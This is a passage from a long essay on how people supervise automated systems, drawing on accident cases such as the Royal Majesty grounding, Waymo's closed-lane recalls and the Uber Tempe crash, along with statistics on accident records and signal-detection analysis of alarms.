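| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
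| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | At or near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

This followed the same pattern as the tank, but in only about two minutes. For the first 73 seconds of the table, the bank hardly changed while the control effort roughly tripled. Then the autopilot reached the limit of its wheel movement, in the same way that the tank's controller reached the limit of its valve.

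The captain did not have his hands on the control wheel and did not regularly check its position. According to the NTSB, the only other sign in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse would have been the airspeed. The heading had changed by only about four degrees by 10:14. The investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

Masking explains how the aircraft reached the autopilot's limit unnoticed, but it explains the next minute less well. From about 10:14 the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator that the captain was watching, showed a growing bank to the right. He had good reason to worry about the airspeed. At its weight the aircraft should have been cruising at about 37,000 feet on three engines, and it kept slowing down while the autopilot held it near 41,000. When he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50,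 the aircraft rolled over and dived. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the instruments properly, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Boeing's training manual already contained a remedy of sorts, an instruction to adjust the rudder after an engine failure on autopilot until the control wheel was roughly centred. A pilot who did this would have been using the wheel to gauge control effort, perhaps without realising it.

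### Royal Majesty: several displays, one source

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the connection had separated enough to interrupt the signal to the GPS receiver. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point, the ship's heading and its speed. The estimate did not correct for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of roughly half a mile an hour for the next 33 hours.

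The autopilot kept the reported position on the planned track, much as the coolant controller keeps a faulty thermometer's reading at 80. The officers had what looked like plenty of confirmation:

- The map on the radar screen showed the ship on its track, using the position that the GPS receiver supplied.
- Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, using figures from the same receiver.
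- An alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and would sound if they differed by more than 200 metres. But both now used the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly.

The officers' checks relied on the same source, just as an operator and a shutdown system might rely on the same thermometer. If three independent checks each miss one failure in ten, only one failure in a thousand will get past all three, but if they all miss the same failures, one in ten still will.

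The receiver indicated the change by chirping for one second, showing small letters on its screen in the chart room, and marking its data as invalid. The autopilot did not check that marker, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting. This failure was also smooth, whereas when the officers had seen GPS trouble before, the map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded.

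Loran-C, an independent navigation system that uses radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, but the officers treated it as a backup and did not deliberately compare it with the GPS. The NTSB thought that an automatic comparison with an alarm might have prevented the accident. The two systems could normally differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so such an alarm might have needed a limit of, say, two miles. At the ship's average rate of drift, the difference would have exceeded that limit in about four hours.

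The ship also had a depth alarm, which the officers normally set to sound with less than 3 metres of water under the keel. It was still at zero, the harbour setting, so it could not give a useful warning. The NTSB estimated that the normal setting might have alerted the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Even evidence from outside the ship seemed to confirm the display. The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. Lookouts later reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer took no action. The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The instruments agreed with one another because they shared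 a source, but that doesn't explain why the second officer gave them more weight than the lookouts.

### Commands mistaken for effects

In March 1979, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened when the pressure rose, as designed, but stuck open when the controls signalled it to close. The valve's indicator lamp went out anyway, because engineers had wired it to the electrical signal rather than to the valve. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported in 1979 that the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

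The lamp accurately showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators needed to know the valve's position. Indirect signs of the leak, such as high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve, were present, but the crew could attribute them to a smaller leak they already knew about. A dormant backup also had a fault. Emergency pumps started automatically to supply water to the steam generators, but closed valves blocked the flow for about the first eight minutes.

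Something similar happened on 1 June 2019 on the Kanazawa Seaside Line, a driverless railway in Yokohama. A train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus set off the wrong way and hit the buffers about 25 metres behind it, injuring more than a dozen passengers. The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the reversal to a break in the wire that carried the direction command to the motor controls. Without a new command, the motors kept the direction of the previous trip. According to the operating company's early account, the equipment on the train and in the station had registered the change of direction as normal, so that confirmation evidently did not depend on which way the motors would turn.

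No automatic check of the train's actual movement against the commanded direction stopped it before it reached the buffers. In this case no controller was compensating for the fault, so anyone on the platform could see the train going backwards. But a train accelerating from rest at one metre per second squared covers 25 metres in about seven seconds, which leaves very little time for somebody to notice, understand and reach a stop button. An automatic check could in principle have cut the power within the first metre or two.

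## What accident records can and cannot show

A regulator who judges automation by its accident record relies mainly on evidence from days without accidents. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such days there are and how often accidents would otherwise occur.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has covered n miles without a death. If the chance of a death is p on each mile, the chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a large p, such a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

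(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

or, in natural logarithms,

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When n trips pass without an accident, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate. After 1,000 such trips, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. It could also be zero, since the rule gives only the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record.

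*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the exact version of this formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pairs the 275 million miles with a rounded rate of one death per 100 million miles, which would require 300 million.

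This is the easiest test, because it assumes that nobody dies. After a single death the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the cars need about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and they repeated all three for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

| What the miles should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
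|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (if no such event occurs) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For deaths, 5 billion miles would give an even chance. The distance also depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Detecting a 5 per cent reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, while detecting a halving would take about 1.1 billion by the same formula.

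Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but the 11 billion miles would still take more than fifty years.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers by a co-author of a follow-up study, treats accident-free miles as adding to the confidence people already have from a car's design and testing. For example, two people might both think that a car kills at either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, but one gives the safer possibility a 90 per cent chance and the other gives it 50 per cent. After 50 million miles without a death, the first should be about 96 per cent sure that the car is the safer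 kind, and the second about 74 per cent. They may still reasonably disagree about whether to license the car, even though they have seen the same record.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

The regulator also needs to know when a system that used to be acceptable has deteriorated. Suppose a railway has had one accident a year for decades, and then a change in maintenance doubles the rate to two.

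A natural way to measure the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is at two accidents a year than at one. Each accident multiplies the ratio by 2, because accidents are twice as probable at the higher rate. Each year that passes divides it by e, about 2.72, because a quiet period counts against the higher rate. After k accidents in t years, therefore,

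log of the likelihood ratio = 0.693 × k − t

At the new rate, k grows by two a year on average, so the evidence grows by 2 × 0.693 − 1, or about 0.39 log units a year. Reaching a ratio of 100, which is 4.6 log units, takes about 12 years. By then the railway has had about 24 accidents, 12 of them caused by the change.

A less demanding regulator might act at a ratio of 10, but even reaching that takes six years. These figures are also averages. With a little luck, the railway might have 19 accidents in the 12 years instead of 24, and the ratio would then be only about 3.

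The regulator can shorten the wait by counting precursors, which are events that cause no harm but share causes with harmful ones, such as a train passing a red signal when the line ahead is empty. If the railway has 100 precursors a year and the change in maintenance doubles them too, the evidence grows by about 39 log units a year and reaches a ratio of 100 in about six weeks. The regulator needs about 24 events whether it counts accidents or precursors, but precursors occur a hundred times as often.

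*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving. Because minor collisions are much more frequent than severe ones, this was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of the two mildest kinds of collision, but it would be nearly useless for comparing death rates.

The six-week figure rests on the strong assumption that precursors rise in step with accidents. Suppose that one kind of precursor leads to nearly all the accidents and makes up 10 of the 100 precursors in a normal year. If that kind doubles and the rest stay the same, the total rises only to 110. A regulator who tracks the total will need about nine and a half years to reach a ratio of 100, which is hardly better than counting accidents. One who tracks the dangerous kind separately will need about 14 months.

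### Rescues, updates and luck

Even a long accident record can mislead, because it may not describe the machine that the regulator is trying to judge.

Suppose an automatic braking system fails ten times a year and the driver catches nine of the failures. The accident record shows one accident. If the company takes this as the brakes' failure rate and removes the driver, it will have ten accidents a year. The driver hides the brake failures much as the controller hid the fouled valve in the tank, and remote assistance can hide a driverless car's difficulties in the same way. Test fleets have this problem too, because a trained operator takes over before most failures turn into crashes. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can work out afterwards what the car would have done without the intervention, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* includes simulated collisions of this sort.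 This recovers some of the missing events, but it requires guessing how other road users would have reacted.

Software updates cause a different problem, because most of a fleet's miles may have been driven on versions no longer in use. If a fleet drove 99 million miles on old versions, at one accident per million miles, and then 1 million on a new version ten times as dangerous, it would have about 109 accidents where a regulator would expect 100. Chance alone often shifts such a total by ten. A regulator who looked at the new version separately would see about ten accidents instead of one. But this works only for fairly common accidents, and each version will probably have far too few miles to show anything about deaths. The same problem arises when a company starts using unchanged software somewhere new, such as on faster roads.

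Outcomes also depend on luck. Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, in which students judged other people's decisions after learning the outcomes. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. They did this even though, when asked, students said that they should not take the outcome into account.

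Regulators have more reason to judge by outcomes than those students, who already had all the information the physician had. A regulator often does not know how well a machine judged a situation, so the outcome provides some evidence, though a single outcome is weak evidence. If a car drives through roadworks and hits nobody, it may have tracked every worker accurately, or the workers may have been on a break.

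### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That works out to three serious crashes instead of about 58, and about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

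The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also adjust for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. They cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with the people now on the road, not with a careful and sober driver.

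Waymo's researchers published the methods in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that Waymo's rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles was 80 per cent lower than the human rate, and in 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo reports that the second paper found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The newest figures use the same methods but have not been published in a journal.

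Some of the evidence comes from outside Waymo's own counts. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76 per cent fewer claims for property damage over 3.8 million miles, and no claims for bodily injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it needs no mileage data, and its results agree in direction with those of Kusano and colleagues. Waymo must also report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

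The record is strong evidence about injuries on ordinary streets, because luck could not plausibly explain 3 serious crashes instead of 58. It does not settle the question of deaths. At the national average rate, 271.3 million miles would result in about three deaths, and Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

The record also pools every software release. If a new release had no serious crash in its first 15 million miles, which is less than four weeks' driving, the rule of three would put its rate below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Showing in the same way that it was no worse than Waymo's own past rate, about 0.011 per million, would take some 270 million miles without one. A release could therefore be several times as dangerous as the ones before it and still compare very well with human drivers. Waymo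 says it uses other methods to decide whether a release is safe enough before it goes on the road, and uses the crash record afterwards to check those methods.

### Cars in closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In April and May 2026, some of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks in Arizona and California. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

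Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. In a recall of this kind, the company formally notifies NHTSA of a defect and its remedy, usually new software. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the June notice described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July.

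The crash record got slightly better over the same months. Waymo's earlier figures, to the end of March, showed 94 per cent fewer serious crashes over 220.6 million miles. Both sets of figures imply three such crashes, so the fleet apparently drove another 50 million miles in the spring without a fourth. The comparison would not have included the entries into roadworks, because it counts only crashes and leaves out freeways.

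*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The events that drew attention came at the end of that period. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. On 6 November, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Potter describes an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. A crash record would not include this rescue by a person outside the vehicle.

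*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the later recall notice in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that on 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could go, to keep them away from closed lanes. On 9 November three more cars drove into a coned-off work area, and Waymo added further limits over the next two days. The company therefore learned within three days that its first measure had not worked, whereas it might have taken months or years to find out if it had waited for an injury.

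On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all of the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. According to CBS News, the DMV also said that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections in response to similar events in May. The freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

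Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in every other market. It replied that the encounters on Route 101, where the three cars had entered the closure, "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and called them "largely isolated incidents". As in earlier disputes, the company could also point to its large reductions in crashes. It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway rides and would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

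The lack of collisions is only mildly reassuring, because Waymo's recall notice covers just 11 entries, in October and November. The rule of three is only approximate for so few events, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 24 per cent for the chance of a collision per entry. Even if one entry in twenty ended in a collision, 11 harmless ones in a row would happen more often than not. The crash reductions don't help much either, since they come from ordinary streets. The word "isolated" also fits badly, because three of the cars were in the same closure. Cars that run the same software can be expected to repeat one another's errors, whereas three human drivers who make the same mistake on the same night may have little in common.

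The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. Each covers the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers. By 30 November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane problem was still to stay off freeways.

The second recall followed a collision. In May a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the road ahead cleared, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had correctly detected the signal and decided to stop, but it did not keep applying the instruction once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

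### Should harm have the last word?

That collision is a point in favour of judging by outcomes, because the forgotten police officer, like the contaminated ingredient in the tank, is a danger that nobody was likely to be counting in advance.

A stronger argument for judging by outcomes is that people want fewer deaths and injuries, and care about closed lanes only because of what might happen in them. A driverless car might enter closed lanes fairly often but spot and avoid every worker, while human drivers enter less often but sometimes do so drunk and at 80 miles an hour. Counting entries would then wrongly rank the human drivers as safer. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, suspects that the car at the police roadblock would not have done much harm, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding things, although he supports the pause. Police reports also give a crash rate for human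 drivers, but nobody seems to count how often people drive into a closed lane and out again.

A company can also improve a precursor count without making anyone safer. It could define an entry narrowly or program its cars to stop dead at the first traffic cone. Stopping dead would reduce entries but probably increase the number of cars hit from behind. Waymo's advantage is already smallest in rear-end crashes, with 48 per cent fewer injury crashes, compared with 96 per cent fewer at intersections. An injury count would eventually show that the company had swapped one danger for another. It is also harder to manipulate because police, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, though Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that perhaps a quarter of injuries go unreported.

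These are good reasons to use harm to decide which precursors are worth counting, but weaker reasons to wait for harm before acting. In the railway example the wait was 12 years, and a driverless fleet would have changed its software many times by then. Waiting for harm also means that people get hurt, which the regulator was trying to prevent.

Not every precursor needs a long statistical history to justify its use. Hard braking is only loosely linked to death, so a regulator would want data before relying on it. But a car that keeps going at speed in a lane where people are working on foot could kill someone if it misses a single detection. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo acknowledged in its recall notice that its cars could continue at high speed after entering a closed lane. Similarly, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses with their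 red lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the software update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. A count of illegal passes can show that violations continued after the remedy, even if no child has been hit.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's expected-cost rule suggests why the DMV could reasonably act on 11 or fewer harmless events. A mistaken restriction makes trips longer and more expensive until the DMV lifts it, while a mistaken delay could kill a road worker. But if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways, the restriction could also lead to deaths, because some passengers will now make the same journeys with human drivers. Only freeway crash rates could settle whether the cars are that much safer. Waymo plans to publish those rates once it has driven enough freeway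 miles, but its driverless cars cannot add to those miles while they are off the freeways.

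## Detecting faults: alarms and human attention

A regulator can take months to gather crash statistics and count precursors, but the tank's operator needs to know about a fouled valve much sooner. She relies on an alarm triggered by the valve's position. An engineer must choose the position that triggers it, and the operator must decide whether to believe it. Both decisions are difficult because real faults are rare.

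### Where to set the limit

Suppose the engineer uses a better measurement than the valve's position. Once an hour, a computer compares the coolant flow with the flow that a clean valve would pass at the same opening, and records any shortfall. With a clean valve, the shortfall averages zero but varies a little because flow meters are imperfect. A fouled valve's shortfall is larger on average but also varies, so some readings could come from either a clean or a fouled valve.

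Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, describes decisions of this kind. Each check has one of four results:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Valve fouled | Hit | Miss |
| Valve clean | False alarm | Correct rejection |

How often each result occurs depends on sensitivity, or how well the measurement separates fouled valves from clean ones, and on the threshold, the shortfall at which the alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. The engineer needs a better measurement to get more hits without more false alarms. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) includes among the theory's advantages that it measures accuracy separately from bias (the readiness to report a fault) and applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

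Suppose the tank's readings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a fouled valve falls short by 4.65 units on average. If the engineer sets the threshold halfway, at 2.33 units, the alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and also sounds in 1 per cent of checks on a clean valve.

### Right 9 per cent of the time

That looks like an excellent alarm. But suppose the valve is fouled in only 1 of every 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks there are then 100 faults, of which the alarm catches 99. There are also 99,900 checks on a clean valve, and 1 per cent of those, or 999, set off the alarm as well. So

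chance that an alarm is right = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

With hourly checks, the operator gets about ten false alarms and one real one every six weeks. The operator can almost always trust the alarm's silence, since only about one silent check in 99,000 hides a fault. Most of the alarms are false because the base rate of faults is low. If the same alarm were used on a valve that fouled in one check out of ten, 92 per cent of its alarms would be real.

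The engineer could wait for two high readings in a row before sounding the alarm. If the errors in successive readings are independent, this cuts false alarms to 1 in 10,000 checks while still catching 98 per cent of faults, and 91 per cent of alarms then indicate real faults. Waiting for the second reading delays the alarm by an hour, which hardly matters for slow fouling but would be disastrous for a burst pipe.

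### Two detectors in series

An alarm signals a possible fault but does not correct it. The operator has to check other readings, decide whether the fault is real and act. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, therefore analysed the alarm and the person as a single detection system, in which a fault is dealt with only if the alarm signals it and the person then judges it to be real.

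The operator, the second detector, has limited time. Suppose she has 600 alarms like this one on her console, each with its own hourly check, and needs ten minutes to deal with each alarm that sounds. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the chemical engineers' professional body, expects each alarm to take about that long. She can then handle six an hour. If more sound, assume she picks six at random.

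| Threshold (units short) | Faults that set off the alarm | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real | Faults the operator gets to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 99.9% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 2.33 | 99% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 3.09 | 94% | 0.1% | 49% | 94% |
| 3.72 | 82% | 0.01% | 89% | 82% |

The most sensitive setting is by far the worst, because about 31 alarms sound each hour and the operator never reaches most of them. An engineer who judged the alarm alone, by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, would choose a setting of 2.33. A setting of 3.09 does better when the operator is included, and it leaves her more than three-quarters of every hour for other work.

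This is a simple case of Sorkin and Woods's main result. They found that designers usually set an alarm to optimise its own hits and false alarms, which does not give the best overall performance, and that taking the operator's workload into account could improve performance a great deal. Their result comes from a mathematical model, so how well it applies in practice depends on how people respond. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2022 preprint, describes earlier evidence that people shift their own threshold towards an aid's verdict, as the theory recommends, but not far enough.

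Sorkin and Woods also assumed that the alarm and the person use partly correlated evidence, so the operator would do better to check an alarm from the flow meter against a different measurement, such as the pressure beyond the valve.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) note in *The Complexity of Signal Detection* that air traffic controllers continually monitor the traffic themselves and act when they detect a potential hazard. An automatic alert therefore supplements a search already under way. The tank's operator can't search for faults in this way while she can see only the temperature.

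### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work while it is silent.

In the simplest account, false alarms make operators less likely to respond when an alarm sounds (compliance), and misses make them less likely to assume all is well when it is silent (reliance). An operator who has answered ten alarms and found the valve clean each time has good reason not to hurry to the eleventh. If the valve once fouls without an alarm, she may start checking it herself every hour, which takes time but could also reveal that the alarm has stopped working.

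Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this account in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic alert. Alerts prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but alerts prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. Perhaps people who hear many false alarms conclude that the device is unreliable in general. That conclusion would be mistaken for the alarm at 2.33 units, which is usually wrong when it sounds but almost never wrong when it is silent.

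A graded alarm, which indicates how likely a fault is, ought to help with compliance. The engineer could set a quiet tone to sound above 2.33 units and a loud one above 3.09. About half the loud tones would signal real faults, compared with about 1 in 180 of the quiet ones, so the operator could act on the loud tones at once and leave the quiet ones until she had time.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on people who had to do a tracking task and also judge whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. They concluded that such alarms can improve how people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. Colcombe's four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby air traffic were less encouraging. More false alarms made people worse at their other task, even when the alerts were graded. Sounds also pulled attention away from that task. This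 may partly explain the disagreement, since people have to hear an alarm, and so break off, before they can learn from its grade that it could have waited. In the tank example, a silent mark on the screen would probably be better than the quiet tone.

### Milford Haven and alarm floods

The calculations so far treat each alarm separately, but in a serious upset one cause can set off hundreds of alarms, and most of them may be true.

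On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at an oil refinery complex in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later there was an explosion. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not built for it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited some 110 metres away.

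In *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), HSE reported that the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's summary lists too many alarms among the failures, along with screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

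Fewer alarms would have helped but might not have been enough. Above all, the operators needed to know that liquid was going into a vessel and not coming out. They could work this out by comparing the flows, but with 275 alarms to get through and no overview, they had little chance to do so. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted computers to check this kind of balance.

### What the standards allow

Alarm standards now set numerical targets. The IChemE Safety Centre gives these for large plants with a central control room, based on an American standard of 2016 and the 2013 edition of a guide by EEMUA, an association of companies that own industrial plants:

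| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About 1 every ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1 per cent |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 |
| Mix of priorities | About 80 per cent low, 15 per cent medium, 5 per cent high |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms sound in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five sound in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 25 times the level at which a flood begins. Alarm standards and guidance keep changing. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a new edition of its alarm standard in December 2022, and EEMUA published the fourth edition of its guide in November 2024.

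The average alarm rate is the easiest target to meet and the least informative about emergencies. Process Online's trade-magazine article *Alarming discoveries* shows half a year of data from a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes but sometimes had more than 100 in ten minutes. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so a single burst of 100 alarms adds only 0.1 alarms per ten minutes to the weekly average. The burst also takes up only 0.1 per cent of the week, well within the target for time in flood, so only the limit on the worst ten minutes would reveal it.

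The IChemE Safety Centre similarly observes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset. For existing plants, it suggests starting with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. The cause is often a faulty instrument or a missing delay, so an engineer can silence many of these alarms without hiding a real fault. Raising all thresholds is riskier, as the last row of the threshold table shows.

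### Long watches and reliable machines

Where no alarm exists, or nobody trusts it, the supervisor has to watch for faults. During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on submarine patrols missed targets, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a plain clock face. Its pointer moved one small step every second, except for 12 double jumps in each half hour. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that subjects who watched for two hours missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three.

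Most of the decline therefore came early. Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible causes. People who miss more signals may have become less able to see them, or less willing to report doubtful ones. Later laboratory work found that in some conditions the cause was reduced willingness. The remedy depends on the cause, since a reminder that faults do occur might make people more willing to report them but wouldn't do much to help tired people see them.

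Unlike Mackworth's subjects, those in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had other tasks besides monitoring. Twenty-four people without pilot training steered a cursor and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge faults. For some subjects the automation corrected the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others it alternated between the two. The subjects had to catch the faults it missed.

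People caught an average of 33 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when its reliability alternated. In a second experiment the subjects had only the gauges to watch, and they monitored well even when reliability was constant. So they could see the failures, but predictable automation led them to look elsewhere when they had other work.

The researchers called this complacency, which suggests a character flaw. Neville Moray, who also studied supervisory control, objected that a missed failure doesn't prove anyone was complacent. A person with three jobs ought to look least often at the one that needs least attention, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. The objection seems right, but designers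 have to expect missed failures whether or not people are complacent.

### Supervising a car

Drivers of SAE Level 2 cars must also monitor the automation, and a missed hazard can kill. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and found the work demanding and stressful. Hazards came far more often in the simulator than on most roads, so the experiment may understate how hard it is to keep watching when nothing happens for weeks.

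The case that made the problem widely known happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car that belonged to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB set out the last seconds in its report of 2019:

- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.
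- 1.2 seconds before, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, because it was concerned about false alarms.
- 0.2 seconds before, an alert sounded.

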